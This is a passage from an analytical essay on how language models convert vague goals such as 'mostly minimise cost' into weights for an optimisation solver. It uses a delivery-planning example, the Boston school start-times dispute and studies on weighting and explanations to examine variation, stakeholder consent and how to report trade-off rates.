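| Weight on cost | Weight on lateness | Runs | Price of a late delivery | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 | $37.50 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 4 | $64 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | $100 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $150 | C |

The weights look fairly consistent, with an average of 0.69 on cost and a standard deviation of about 0.1. But the highest price is four times the lowest, and the runs return three different plans. The chance that two of the runs, picked at random, chose the same plan is

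agreement = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

where N is the number of runs and nₖ is the number that chose plan k. Here A has three runs, B has six and C has one, so agreement is (6 + 30 + 0) ÷ 90, or 40%.

Only 22% of pairs of runs have the same weights, but a firm that compared weights alone would overstate the problem, because different weights can produce the same plan. For example, the runs with prices of $64 and $100 lead to the same vans going out.

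The firm should also check how much the disagreements matter. It can score each plan at each run's price and compare the total with the best total available at that price:

| Price of a late delivery | Extra cost of A | Extra cost of B | Extra cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $37.50 | $0 | $250 | $1,688 |
| $64 | $286 | $0 | $1,036 |
| $100 | $1,000 | $0 | $500 |
| $150 | $2,250 | $250 | $0 |

These extra costs include the value of late deliveries at each price. If the manager's price is in this range, plan B is never more than $250 worse than the best plan, so getting B by mistake does little harm. Plan A can be $2,250 worse and plan C $1,688 worse.

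The firm can find out where the variation comes from by repeating the test with several wordings that the manager considers equivalent, and then with another model. If runs with the same wording agree 90% of the time but runs with different wordings agree only 50% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from the wording, so lowering the temperature won't help much.

Testing only exact repeats at temperature zero would be misleading. If 0.7 is the most likely weight, every run would return plan B and agreement would be 100%, even though the model would produce a different weight 60% of the time at temperature 1.

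### Averaging the runs

Averaging the runs can give a steadier number. In the example, the average weights are 0.69 and 0.31, which give a price of $67 and lead to plan B. If the ten runs reflect the model's true frequencies, another batch of ten would also lead to plan B about 98% of the time. This would prevent the waste of alternating between plans A and C, even if the price is wrong.

The chosen plan can depend on whether the firm averages the weights or the resulting prices. If one run gives cost a weight of 0.95 and another gives it 0.6, averaging the weights produces a price of $44 and leads to plan A, while averaging the two prices produces $54 and leads to plan B.

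More runs bring the average closer to the model's usual answer, which may be far from the manager's. If each run is independent, the expected squared error is

(model's average price − manager's price)² + variance ÷ number of runs

Only the second part of the error shrinks as the number of runs grows. In the example, the average price is $72 and the standard deviation is about $34. If the manager's price is $200, the typical error is about $132 with one run and $128 with the average of ten. The firm still gets plan B, even though the manager would have chosen plan C.

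An average can also hide two plausible readings of a request that the split between runs would reveal. Suppose that in five runs, the model treats customer happiness as little more than a tie-breaker and sets the penalty for a late delivery at $10. In the other five, the model treats it as a serious commitment and sets the penalty at $200. The average penalty is $105, which leads to plan B, although every run led to plan A or plan C.

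If some runs produce a ranking and others a weighted sum, the objectives can't be sensibly averaged. The firm could instead choose the plan that comes out best in the most runs, which in the example is B, with six out of ten. But all ten runs come from the same model, so this count is no better than an average as evidence of what the manager wants.

### Fixing the number in advance

A firm can remove the variation by using one price for every request, but it then ignores the priority stated in each request. With a fixed price of $64, the solver returns plan B for both "mostly minimise cost" and "customers come first at any price".

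Saving the code from one run and reusing it every day has a similar effect. The weights stop changing, but the firm keeps whichever weights that run produced. With the frequencies in the example, the firm has a 30% chance of being left with plan A and a 10% chance of being left with plan C.

Fixed penalties have the advantage that someone can review them, and similar requests from two depots get similar treatment. A penalty may well represent the firm's priorities if the delivery manager chose it, but one that a programmer copied from a model's first answer doesn't become the manager's choice just because the firm has used it for a year.

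### When variation is harmless

Variation in the weights is harmless if every price falls between the same two breakpoints, because the plan stays the same. Different plans can also be harmless if, at any price the manager would accept, the extra cost of choosing one over another is too small for the firm to care about. The firm should set the largest extra cost it would ignore before it sees the results.

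To show that variation is harmless, a test would need to cover exact repeats, rewordings and changes of model, using data from several days. The breakpoints shift as costs and routes change, so prices of $64 and $100 might lead to the same plan today and different plans tomorrow.

Ten runs are too few to establish much. If a share q of all runs would return a different plan, the chance that n runs all agree on the usual one is

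(1 − q)ⁿ

If 26% of runs produced a different plan, ten runs would still all agree about 5% of the time. So ten identical plans can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that a quarter of future runs would differ. Ruling out a share of 5% or more at the same confidence level takes 59 identical plans in a row.

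## Has the stakeholder made the trade-off that the weight implies?

Fifty-nine identical plans would show the model is consistent, but the penalty behind them may be one that nobody at the firm chose. Suppose the model always sets the penalty for a late delivery at $64, so the solver returns plan B. This plan costs $1,000 more than the cheapest one and leaves 20 customers with late parcels. The manager who typed "mostly minimise cost, but keep customers happy" may think the software just found the best plan.

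The argument that the stakeholder has not made the trade-off starts from the request, which gives at most an order of priority. To return a single plan, the solver needs an exchange rate between the goals or a substitute, such as a limit. The plan depends on that rate, but nobody with the authority to set it has chosen it or agreed to it. On this argument, the language model has made a value judgment that belonged to someone else, without anyone noticing.

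Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls such a rate a "value trade-off" and identifies 12 important mistakes that people often make when making one. Even someone who tries to set a rate may therefore get it wrong.

### How far the argument holds

The word "mostly" only ranks the priorities, but other requests include amounts the model can use. If the manager writes "we refund $80 for every late parcel", or the model finds that refund in a customer contract, it can use $80 as the minimum penalty for a late parcel instead of inventing one. The figure is a minimum because the refund doesn't account for customers who never order again. If the manager writes "stay within $12,000", the model has a spending limit.

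Every plan implies a trade-off, with or without a formula. A dispatcher who picks plan B by hand also accepts 20 late deliveries to save money, so a firm can't avoid the problem by avoiding weights. But a plan can imply a trade-off that nobody has considered. If a company never gets round to fitting smoke alarms, that implies a price for its workers' safety, but it doesn't show that anyone there decided on that price.

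The plan doesn't always depend on the rate. If every price the manager might accept lies between the same two breakpoints, the same plan is best at all of them, and the model can pick any one. It isn't enough for a plan to be best over a wide range of prices. Plan D is best at every price above $600, but a model that picks $1,000 still overspends badly for a manager who would pay only $100.

### Importance depends on what is at stake

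Even the order of priority may tell us little, because it can change with the available options. Suppose a manager would pay exactly $75 to avoid a late delivery and is choosing among A, B, C and D. Cost can vary by $6,000 and lateness by 40 deliveries, worth $3,000 to this manager, so cost is twice as important as lateness. The next day, only A and B are available. Cost can now vary by $1,000 and lateness by 20 deliveries, worth $1,500, so lateness is one and a half times as important as cost.

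The manager's preferences haven't changed, and B is the best plan on both days. But a model that reuses "cost is twice as important" with the second day's ranges will price a late delivery at $25 and choose plan A.

Decision analysts deal with this by asking about swings, the improvements that are available on each goal. The manager imagines a plan with the worst figure on each goal, here $16,000 and 40 late deliveries, and says whether they would first cut the bill to $10,000 or cut late deliveries to zero. They then say how much the other improvement is worth relative to the first. If they choose the $6,000 saving and say that eliminating late deliveries is worth half as much, avoiding 40 late deliveries is worth $3,000, or $75 each. Slides from INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, list "not using swing weights" among the mistakes that can lead a team to select a poor design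 or damage the credibility of its study.

"Mostly minimise cost" doesn't specify how much the objectives vary between plans. The manager may have had a typical day in mind, when the cheapest and most expensive plans differ by thousands of dollars. On a day when they differ by $200, the same manager might want to minimise late deliveries and ignore cost. A language model given only that sentence can't determine which kind of day the manager meant.

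### Rates that form when someone asks

More fundamentally, the manager may have had no trade-off rate for the model to override. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) sets out the mathematics of value trade-offs. Theorems establish that an informed, rational decision maker has such trade-offs, but *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* points out that real people are not necessarily rational.

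Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews experiments which suggest that people often form preferences while answering a question. In one, gamblers at a Las Vegas casino compared two bets. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average.

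The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named their lowest selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Economists repeated the experiment with stronger incentives and other safeguards, expecting the contradiction to vanish, but it remained.

Another experiment was closer to the delivery problem. When people chose directly between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his co-authors suggest that the gap arises because people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they fill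 in a missing figure.

A delivery manager could contradict themselves in the same way. Suppose the manager prefers plan B to plan C, which implies a price below $133 per late delivery. The same manager might say $14,000 when asked what C would have to cost to be as good as B. That is $3,000 more than B for 15 fewer late deliveries, or $200 each. Neither answer obviously reflects the manager's real price.

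These results make it less likely that the manager has an exact rate in mind for the model to override. But a manager who can't choose between $100 and $200 may still be sure that 43 cents is too low, so the results don't show that every rate is equally acceptable. Slovic also applies the idea of constructed preferences mainly to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The contradictions disappeared in two market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A manager who has handled complaints about late parcels every day for ten years may have a fairly stable rate.

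A manager who has no rate yet still has the right to set one, just as a couple who haven't discussed their baby's name would still object if the hospital filled in the form. If preferences form during questioning, whoever asks the questions strongly influences them, and a model that never asks leaves the manager out altogether. Slovic describes work with two colleagues on surveys that ask what people would pay to protect the environment. They compared the designers of such surveys to architects rather than archaeologists, because people may have no finished answer to uncover and the designers should help them build a defensible one.

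### Human analysts choose weights too

Before language models, a human analyst often chose the weights, sometimes with no more authority than a chatbot has. Analysts also choose the formula that combines the scores. Kujawski's *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* uses the women's figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics to show that several widely used formulas can rank the same competitors differently from the same information. Anyone who objects to a language model's weights should therefore explain why an analyst's would be better.

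Human engineers also turn priorities into weights, as language models do, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) criticises them for it. In one of its examples, an engineer writing software for a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant might set a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power and a smaller penalty for failing to irrigate the fields. The engineer then runs the software and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable.

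An engineer who sets the weights has to guess both what the real decision maker, such as a government, cares about and what the software will do with the numbers. The effects are hard to predict because doubling a weight may not double the result, and changing it between two breakpoints has no effect. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the practice gives engineers power they shouldn't have, at least over important decisions.

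They favour methods that keep the goals separate, so they are arguing for their own field. Their evidence also supports the practical half of the case better than the moral half. They describe two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single fixed score and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the goals, and some of its results were better. An engineer who settles on one formula early can therefore miss good options, but the studies don't show who should choose among them.

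The comparison with human analysts therefore extends the complaint to them without answering it. It also leaves out how the better analysts work. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the standard workflow in decision analysis, in which the analyst presents the alternatives before asking about preferences. The survey treats fixing the weights in advance as reasonable when they are already known.

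Analysts have also asked stakeholders directly about their trade-offs. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) worked out trade-offs among ten measures of a consulting firm's success by assessing its members' preferences. In *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, Keeney (1975) did the same for eleven measures of energy policy, including deaths, radioactive waste and electricity generated, and printed a detailed dialogue that explains why the analyst asked each question.

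A language model could hold a dialogue like that, probably at a much lower cost, but a tool that turns one sentence into one plan skips it. A popular model that tends to undervalue punctuality could also affect thousands of firms, whereas a consultant with the same habit affects a few clients. None of those firms would know that the others had been given the same weight.

### What approving a plan shows

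Suppose the manager looks at plan B and accepts it. It seems natural to say that the manager has agreed to the trade-off, however the model arrived at it, because managers are responsible for results, not for equations. A finance director who signs a budget accepts hundreds of trade-offs without examining each one, and no large organisation could function if its directors had to examine them all.

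But what the manager's approval reveals depends on which other plans they saw:

| Plans the manager saw | Price per late delivery that fits approving B |
|---|---|
| B only | Any |
| B and D | At most $250 |
| A and B | At least $50 |
| A, B and C | $50 to $133 |
| All five | $50 to $133 |

A manager who accepts plan B without seeing any alternatives hasn't ruled out any price on late deliveries. The manager might accept B because it is better than yesterday's plan, or because the vans leave in ten minutes. The manager might also believe that 20 late deliveries are unavoidable, when another $2,000 would reduce them to 5.

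Medicine has a similar problem. A patient who agrees to surgery without hearing that tablets might work as well hasn't chosen it over the tablets. Slovic discusses an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who accepted that doctors help construct patients' preferences by how they inform patients and frame the options. MacLean concluded that consent requires a more involved and interactive process than usual, in which doctors are aware of their influence and avoid dominating the patient.

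A manager's approval of a delivery plan can reasonably count as accepting the trade-off if the manager knows that there are cheaper plans and more punctual ones, sees roughly what the nearest ones offer, has time to pick another and has the authority to spend the money. A manager who looks at plans A, B and C and picks B has made the trade-off, even without seeing the weight.

The finance director's case is different because the director relies on department heads, who chose their own trade-offs and can answer for them. Approving a plan without seeing alternatives can work when somebody further down made the trade-off knowingly. But if the director trusts the manager, the manager trusts the software, and the software's weight came from a language model's first guess, nobody has made the trade-off.

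A manager can also deliberately leave the decision to the model. A manager who says "Use your judgement on lateness, but don't spend more than $12,000" has accepted in advance any plan within the limit, so the model may choose plan B. "Mostly minimise cost" might be meant the same way, but the manager might also not realise there is a decision to delegate.

### Boston's school start times

A 2017 public dispute shows what can happen when people agree to goals before they see a plan. Boston Public Schools held a competition to redesign its bus routes and school hours. The winners, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of MIT, wrote an algorithm that could search an enormous number of timetables in about half an hour.

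*Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, lists the district's goals. The district wanted teenagers to start later so that they could sleep longer, and younger children to get home before dark. It also wanted to support children with special needs, cut transport costs and share the best start times more equally among racial groups. The engineers followed the district's own equity guidelines, and the school committee voted for the change.

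The district consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, partly through 17 community meetings. But it didn't clearly explain to them how the new hours would change students' days, and families had no chance to try out the model. The timetable it published in December 2017 changed the start times of 84% of schools. Some young children would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and parents with children at different schools faced up to three bus schedules.

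More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan. Parents filled a committee meeting with signs such as "Families over algorithms". The MIT team noticed that most critics came from wealthier areas, but the NAACP also opposed the plan, because poorer households would find it harder to rearrange their lives. Later that month, the district dropped the new start times. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) quotes superintendent Tommy Chang, who wrote that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

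The district kept the algorithm's bus routes, which saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. It gave up as much as $15 million more in savings by dropping the new hours.

The plan's fairness depended on the measure. According to the Regulatory Review, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most popular slot. Under the old timetable, white students did best, with 39% in that slot. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) gives Chang's figures for starts before 8 a.m. Under the old timetable, 10% of white children, 27% of Latino children and 31% of black children started that early. The new one would have made the groups more equal by raising the share in every group to just under half of elementary school children.

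In Boston, officials with the authority to set the goals had done so, rather than leaving engineers to invent values by themselves. In *Don’t blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017), the local parents' group QUEST asked why people were blaming algorithms for political decisions. Officials had the power to make the trade-off, but the families who would live with it hadn't seen it. A parent could support more sleep for teenagers and still reject a plan that achieved it by making a six-year-old start school at 7:15.

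Accounts differ on what the committee had approved. The Regulatory Review describes a vote in principle, while GBH's *Boston Schools Start Time Change Met With Fury From Parents* (2017) reported that the committee had approved the new times. A vote in principle would support the timetable about as much as the delivery manager's sentence supports plan B.

It's unclear whether better explanations would have saved the plan. Joichi Ito of MIT thought people would have found the timetable better overall if they had understood its goals. Goodman allows that too many families might have found it unacceptable however the district explained it. She suggests the team could have rerun the program with more weight on keeping existing hours, which might have won more support but would have made the timetable less equal. Choosing between those outcomes would still have been a political decision.

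Delarue and Martin later joined a similar project in San Francisco. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes a system that let policymakers explore timetables themselves. According to the Darden School of Business, where Delarue works, the tools contained thousands of reasonable options. The district changed the hours of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. This fits the view that people accept trade-offs more readily when they have seen the alternatives. However, San Francisco is a different city, and a new California law on start times was already pushing the district towards a change, so we can't attribute the difference in outcome to the tools alone.

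The Boston case is indirect evidence about language models. The Boston team had official guidelines and months of feedback, while a model that turns one sentence into weights has far less information. But a firm can change tomorrow's delivery plan much more easily than a city can change its school day. The case doesn't show how often language models pick trade-off rates that their users would reject.

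### Telling a delegated choice from an unnoticed one

Approval records don't show whether a manager deliberately left the trade-off to the model or never noticed it, because the manager clicks "accept" in both cases. An instruction written before the model runs is better evidence that the delegation was deliberate, especially if it specifies what the model may decide and within what limits. An instruction written after a complaint is much weaker evidence.

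If no instruction exists, someone can ask the manager straight after the approval, "Could tomorrow's plan have had fewer late deliveries?" A manager who says no hasn't noticed the trade-off. One who says "yes, for more money, but I leave that to the system" has probably delegated it. Because people may invent such explanations afterwards, the questioner should also ask roughly how much it would cost to get down to five late deliveries. If the manager guesses $200 and the real figure is $2,000, the manager has accepted a very different trade-off from the one in the plan.

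In an experiment, researchers could recruit managers who write similar requests, give half of them plan B and half plan C, and ask each whether they approve. They would then show everyone both plans and let them switch. If nearly everyone approved at first, but most of those given plan B then switched to C, their initial approval would be poor evidence that they had accepted B's trade-off.

If both groups mostly kept the plan they had, the result would be harder to interpret, because the managers might have been happy to leave the choice to the model or might have stuck with whatever was in front of them. Researchers could better distinguish the two if they had asked the managers beforehand who should decide what a late delivery is worth, and which prices they would find unacceptable. A manager who delegated the choice within those limits should reject a plan that falls outside them.

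A firm with a long history of approvals can run an easier check. Occasionally, it shows managers plan C together with a plan that is worse on both goals, which costs $13,500 and has 8 late deliveries. The firm stops the worse plan before any van leaves. If managers approve the worse plan as readily as they approve other plans, their earlier approvals are weak evidence that they accepted any trade-off.

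## Does reporting the exchange rate make the trade-off visible?

A manager who approves plan B may not know that the software assigned a price to late deliveries. The obvious remedy is to print that price next to the plan. It is already in the code, so the manager doesn't have to answer any questions. A manager who would pay $200 to avoid a late delivery can then see that the software valued avoiding one at only $64. This works only if the program calculates the price correctly and the manager understands it well enough to object.

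### Recovering the rate

For a weighted sum, the exchange rate is

(rise in the objective from one more late delivery) ÷ (rise in the objective from one more dollar)

With range-normalised weights of 0.7 for cost and 0.3 for lateness, one more late delivery adds 0.3 ÷ 40 to the objective and one more dollar adds 0.7 ÷ 6,000. Dividing the first by the second again gives about $64 per late delivery. If a program leaves out the ranges and divides 0.3 by 0.7, it gets 0.43, which means only that avoiding all 40 late deliveries is worth 43% of a $6,000 saving, or about $2,570.

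The rate can vary within a single objective. A penalty with a target of 15 late deliveries adds nothing for the 15th and its full weight for the 16th, so the report has to give the target as well as the weight. With a squared penalty, the rate rises with each late delivery. If the penalty is 5v² dollars for v late deliveries, the marginal rate (the slope of the penalty) is 10v dollars per late delivery, which is $20 at v = 2 and $100 at v = 10.

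Even the correct marginal rate can mislead when plans are far apart. Under cost + 5v², plan B scores $13,000 and plan C scores $13,125, so the solver returns B. The marginal rate at B's 20 late deliveries is $200, yet the solver has just refused to pay $133 each to avoid 15 of them. The penalty gets cheaper as lateness falls, so the useful figure is the average over the gap between the two plans:

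5 × (20² − 5²) ÷ (20 − 5) = $125

Weights on different kinds of penalty aren't comparable either. The example in the GAMS manual puts a weight of 5 on a squared violation and a weight of 2 on a plain one. The squared penalty has a lower marginal rate than the plain one until its violation reaches 0.2, so below that point the constraint with the larger weight is the weaker one.

A limit has no weight to convert into an exchange rate, but in a linear model it has a shadow price, which is how much the best achievable objective changes for each unit the limit moves. The delivery problem becomes linear if the firm can alternate between plans and the limit applies to the daily average. The table compares that case with a single day, when the firm can run only one plan.

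| Late deliveries allowed | Average cost if plans can alternate | Cheapest single plan |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $11,000 | B, $11,000 |
| 15 | $11,667 | E, $12,500 |
| 14 | $11,800 | E, $12,500 |
| 12 | $12,067 | E, $12,500 |
| 11 | $12,200 | C, $13,000 |

In the middle column, each reduction of the limit by one between 20 and 5 adds $133. This amount is the shadow price, which most solvers report for linear models without extra work. If the limit is on cost instead, the shadow price is in late deliveries per dollar, here 0.0075, and the program has to divide 1 by it to get $133.

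*OptiChat* (2025) describes a system for questioning optimisation models in ordinary language. The system uses shadow prices only for small changes to models without whole-number variables. The delivery problem shows why the changes must be small. Extrapolating from the shadow price of $133 at a limit of 15 gives an average cost of $13,667 for eliminating late deliveries. The actual average cost is $16,000, because eliminating the last five late deliveries costs $600 each.

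A single day's plan has no useful shadow price. Lowering the limit on late deliveries from 15 to 14 changes nothing, while lowering it from 12 to 11 adds $500 to the cost. The program therefore has to keep changing the limit and solving again until the plan changes. It can then report that allowing 20 late deliveries would save $1,500 and that allowing only 11 would cost another $500.

A program that relies on the solver for this figure can get it wrong. SAILOR, by Sadeghi and colleagues, uses shadow prices to help rank its questions and counts them as zero if the solver doesn't supply them. That is harmless when they are one of four measures in a ranking, but a report that did the same would show the manager that the limit of 15 was free, when it raises the bill by $2,500.

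If the limit comes from a contract, $133 is the cost of meeting it, and it would be wrong to tell the manager that they value a punctual delivery at that amount.

A strict ranking has no finite exchange rate, so the program can only report a bound, such as "at least $600 per late delivery" when lateness ranks first or "at most $50" when cost ranks first. Because the bound depends on the day's plans even though the ranking stays the same, a manager needs to see both.

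### A sample report

For the delivery problem with range-normalised weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the report could read:

> The software chose **plan B**, which costs $11,000 and has 20 late deliveries. Its weights value avoiding one late delivery at about $64, and plan B is the best choice at any value from $50 to $133. Below $50, the choice would be plan A, which costs $1,000 less and has 20 more late deliveries. Above $133, it would be plan C, which costs $2,000 more and has 15 fewer. Plan E ($12,500, 12 late deliveries) is also possible, but no choice of weights would select it. The software inferred the 0.7 weight for cost from "mostly minimise cost", as your request did not give a number.

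"Up to" is important because $64 isn't what the firm pays. Moving from A to B costs only $50 for each late delivery avoided.

The line about plan E adds information that the price doesn't include. A manager who has promised a client no more than 15 late deliveries could see the $64 price, consider it reasonable and never learn that plan E keeps the promise and costs $500 less than plan C.

The last line requires the program to track where its numbers came from. SAILOR's method of checking each number in the code against the request is a good start, but Sadeghi and colleagues note that it doesn't recognise "forty" as 40. Matching by value alone could also wrongly attribute an invented $80 penalty to the manager because the request mentions vans that hold 80 parcels.

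### How an extra plan changes the price

Suppose the software that generates plans adds one that sends every parcel by taxi, at a cost of $25,000 with no late deliveries. Plan D also has no late deliveries and costs $9,000 less, so nobody would choose the taxis. But if the code recalculates the ranges, the range of cost grows from $6,000 to $15,000:

| | Without the taxi plan | With the taxi plan |
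|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Range of cost | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| Price of a late delivery | $64 | $161 |
| Best plan | B | C |

The firm now spends another $2,000 because of a plan it would never run. A report that gave only the weights would look the same on both days. Keeping the price at $64 would require changing the weights to about 0.85 and 0.15.

ParetoChat's published example has the same weakness. The user asks for a plan that balances cost and delivery time equally, and the system reports that it gave each goal a weight of 50%. Ceyhan lists the 14 possible plans, with costs from €5,000 to €101,000 and average delivery times from 30 to 50 minutes. Because the program rescales both goals by those ranges, equal weights mean paying up to €4,800 to shorten the average delivery time by one minute, which few users would guess from "50%".

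Four of the 14 plans are worse than another plan on one goal and no better on the other. Removing them before the calculation raises the rate to €5,000. At that rate, the plan ParetoChat chose ties with a plan that costs €5,000 more. Filtering out such plans would prevent the taxi problem, but adding or removing an efficient plan at either extreme would still change the ranges.

In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) recommends fixing the scale instead. The decision maker chooses which price scores 0 and which scores 10, based on experience rather than on the available options. For three televisions that cost between $5,050 and $5,200, those prices might be $6,000 and $4,000. The $150 difference then covers less than a tenth of the scale, whereas normalising by range would stretch it across the whole scale.

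Monat also uses an invented example to show how badly the weights can mislead. A car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. When each attribute is rescaled by its range, the cheapest car wins easily, although the most expensive one gets 4 more miles per gallon and scores 3 points higher out of 10 on both performance and style.

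Turning the weights into rates exposes the mistake. Under the formula, an extra mile per gallon is worth about $7, and an extra point of performance or style is worth less than $10. The better car's advantages are therefore worth only $86 in total, less than the extra $200 it costs. A buyer who had agreed that price matters seven times as much as performance would probably object to those figures.

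### Whether people correct the weights themselves

A report of the weights might be enough if people adjusted them when the range changed, but experiments since the 1970s suggest that they mostly don't. Researchers measure this with an index that is 1 if people adjust their weights as much as the mathematics requires and 0 if they don't adjust them at all. (A language model that writes 0.7 and 0.3 every morning, whatever the plans, would score 0.)

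*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) used two experiments to compare three ways of asking people for weights. In the first, people say how important each attribute is. In the second, swing weighting, they judge improvements from the worst level of each attribute to the best. *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (2009) describes a version in which people give 100 points to the improvement they would make first and then score the others. A manager who gave 100 points to saving $6,000 and 43 to avoiding 40 late deliveries would be valuing each avoided late delivery at about $64. In the third method, trade-off weighting, people compare two imaginary options and adjust one until both seem equally good.

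| Question | Range sensitivity in Fischer's experiments |
|---|---|
| How important is each attribute? | 0.12 |
| How much is each swing worth? | 0.62 |
| When are two options equally good? | 0.63 to 0.78 |

The figures in Monat's review support asking about concrete amounts, though even the best method fell short of 1. Fischer found that trade-off judgements gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other methods did, so the same manager will give somewhat different exchange rates in answer to different questions.

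*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports the same shortfall, which was smaller with a regression procedure than when people gave ratios directly.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants. The weights hardly changed with the range of options. The researchers suggested that the students already had a plausible range in mind, so people who ignore the range they are given aren't necessarily being careless. A manager who agrees to "70% cost" may likewise be thinking of the range on a normal day, which may differ from the range in the code. A price in dollars avoids this mismatch.

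### What users do with explanations

The closest test of whether such explanations help comes from robotics. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) studied a robot that has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or disturbing people in private areas. The planning software minimises a weighted sum. To explain a route, it looks for alternatives that do better on each goal in turn, then lists what each would gain and lose, with a statement that the gain isn't worth the loss. For example, an alternative route might be five minutes shorter but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4.

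In the experiment, people judged whether the robot's route was the best one for a given set of preferences. A delivery manager has to make similar judgements. The explanations significantly improved both people's accuracy and their confidence. Improving both matters because a report that only made managers more confident would do harm.

The explanations gave differences between whole routes, not a rate such as minutes per collision, so the result supports the sample report's comparison of B with A and C more directly than it supports the $64 figure. The method for finding alternatives is also useful because it sets a limit on the goal to be improved instead of relying on different weights, so it could find plan E in the delivery problem. If the search starts from B and requires fewer than 20 late deliveries, E is the cheapest plan.

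People who use a tool for work may read very little of its explanations. In a tool called R-XIMO, the user sets a target for each goal, and the tool finds an efficient plan close to those targets. If the user then wants to improve one goal, the tool estimates which other target limits it most and suggests relaxing that one. An expert in Finnish forest management used it twice to balance timber income, stored carbon and wildlife habitat. He liked the one-line suggestions and thought they saved him several attempts, but he hadn't read the explanations because they were too long.

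When he asked how to increase income, the tool suggested accepting less stored carbon. He refused and asked for more carbon instead. The suggestion showed him a trade-off he didn't want to make, although it gave only the direction of the trade-off and not the exchange rate. The case involved one person and no comparison group, so it shows that such a tool can work but not how often it does.

*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes similar reactions from experts who reviewed explanations of recommended machine settings. They skipped the detailed breakdowns to look for the recommendation, and they wanted rounded figures, such as 165 bar instead of 166.8. One reviewer couldn't follow the section on the raw statistical scores. These reactions are a reason to put the plan and the price in the first two lines of the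 delivery report and to leave out the weights unless someone asks for them.

Earlier users of strictness sliders couldn't tell what a given value would do, and this difficulty led to U-Define. Slider values have no units, so the difficulty is evidence against showing users weights such as 0.7 and 0.3, but weaker evidence against showing a rate with units, such as "$64 per late delivery".

One of Ceyhan's sessions with real dispatch data shows how a visible rate might help someone correct the software. The user asked ParetoChat to minimise delivery delay, then asked twice more for the lowest delay it could achieve. The model gave delivery delay a weight of 0.8 and the other two goals 0.1 each, and kept those weights when the user repeated the request. All the goals were in minutes, so the objective would trade at most eight extra minutes of travel to pickups for one minute less delay.

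At the third attempt, the weights changed to 0.9 and 0.05, a rate of 18 to 1. Delivery delay fell by 3 minutes and travel to pickups rose by 35, or about 12 extra minutes of travel for each minute of delay saved. The new rate allowed this exchange, which the old rate had ruled out. The user got a strict ranking only by asking for the "lexicographic method" by name.

Ceyhan concludes that users need to see the scalarisation parameters and be able to correct them. A user who knows the word "lexicographic" can make sense of a list of weights, but an operations manager would have a better chance with "this plan gives up at most eight minutes of pickup time to save one minute of delay". That wording makes it plain that the trade-off isn't what "the minimum you can achieve" means.

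### False precision

Critics can object that "$64" looks like a measurement when it is only a language model's interpretation of the word "mostly". Rounding the figure and stating that the software inferred it both help a little. Showing the range from $50 to $133 helps more, because the manager can see that the exact figure within it doesn't affect today's plan.

*Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) gives a board this kind of threshold for a decision about a port. One option was generally stable when the researchers varied the scores by 10% in either direction, 10,000 times. But if the board gave cost and profit equal weights of at least 0.335 each, a different option would always be best. The board only has to decide whether these two weights should be at least 0.335, not exactly what they should be. A threshold in dollars would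 be easier to judge and wouldn't depend on how the analysts scaled the scores.

The manager could also give a range instead of a single price. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study on invasive species, has an expert compare outcomes that differ from a realistic reference case, and accepts ranges as answers. It uses this method instead of ordinary swing weighting because swing weighting asks about unnatural combinations with every attribute but one at its worst. The expert's answers define a set of possible weights, and the analysts need to check only its corners, which in the delivery problem are the two ends of the manager's price range.

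A range can also mislead. "Plan B is best from $50 to $133" describes the available plans, but a manager could easily read it as an estimate of what a late delivery costs the firm, with the true figure probably somewhere in the middle. The sample report may need a sentence to rule out that reading, which would make the report longer and less likely to be read.

### Anchoring on the displayed number

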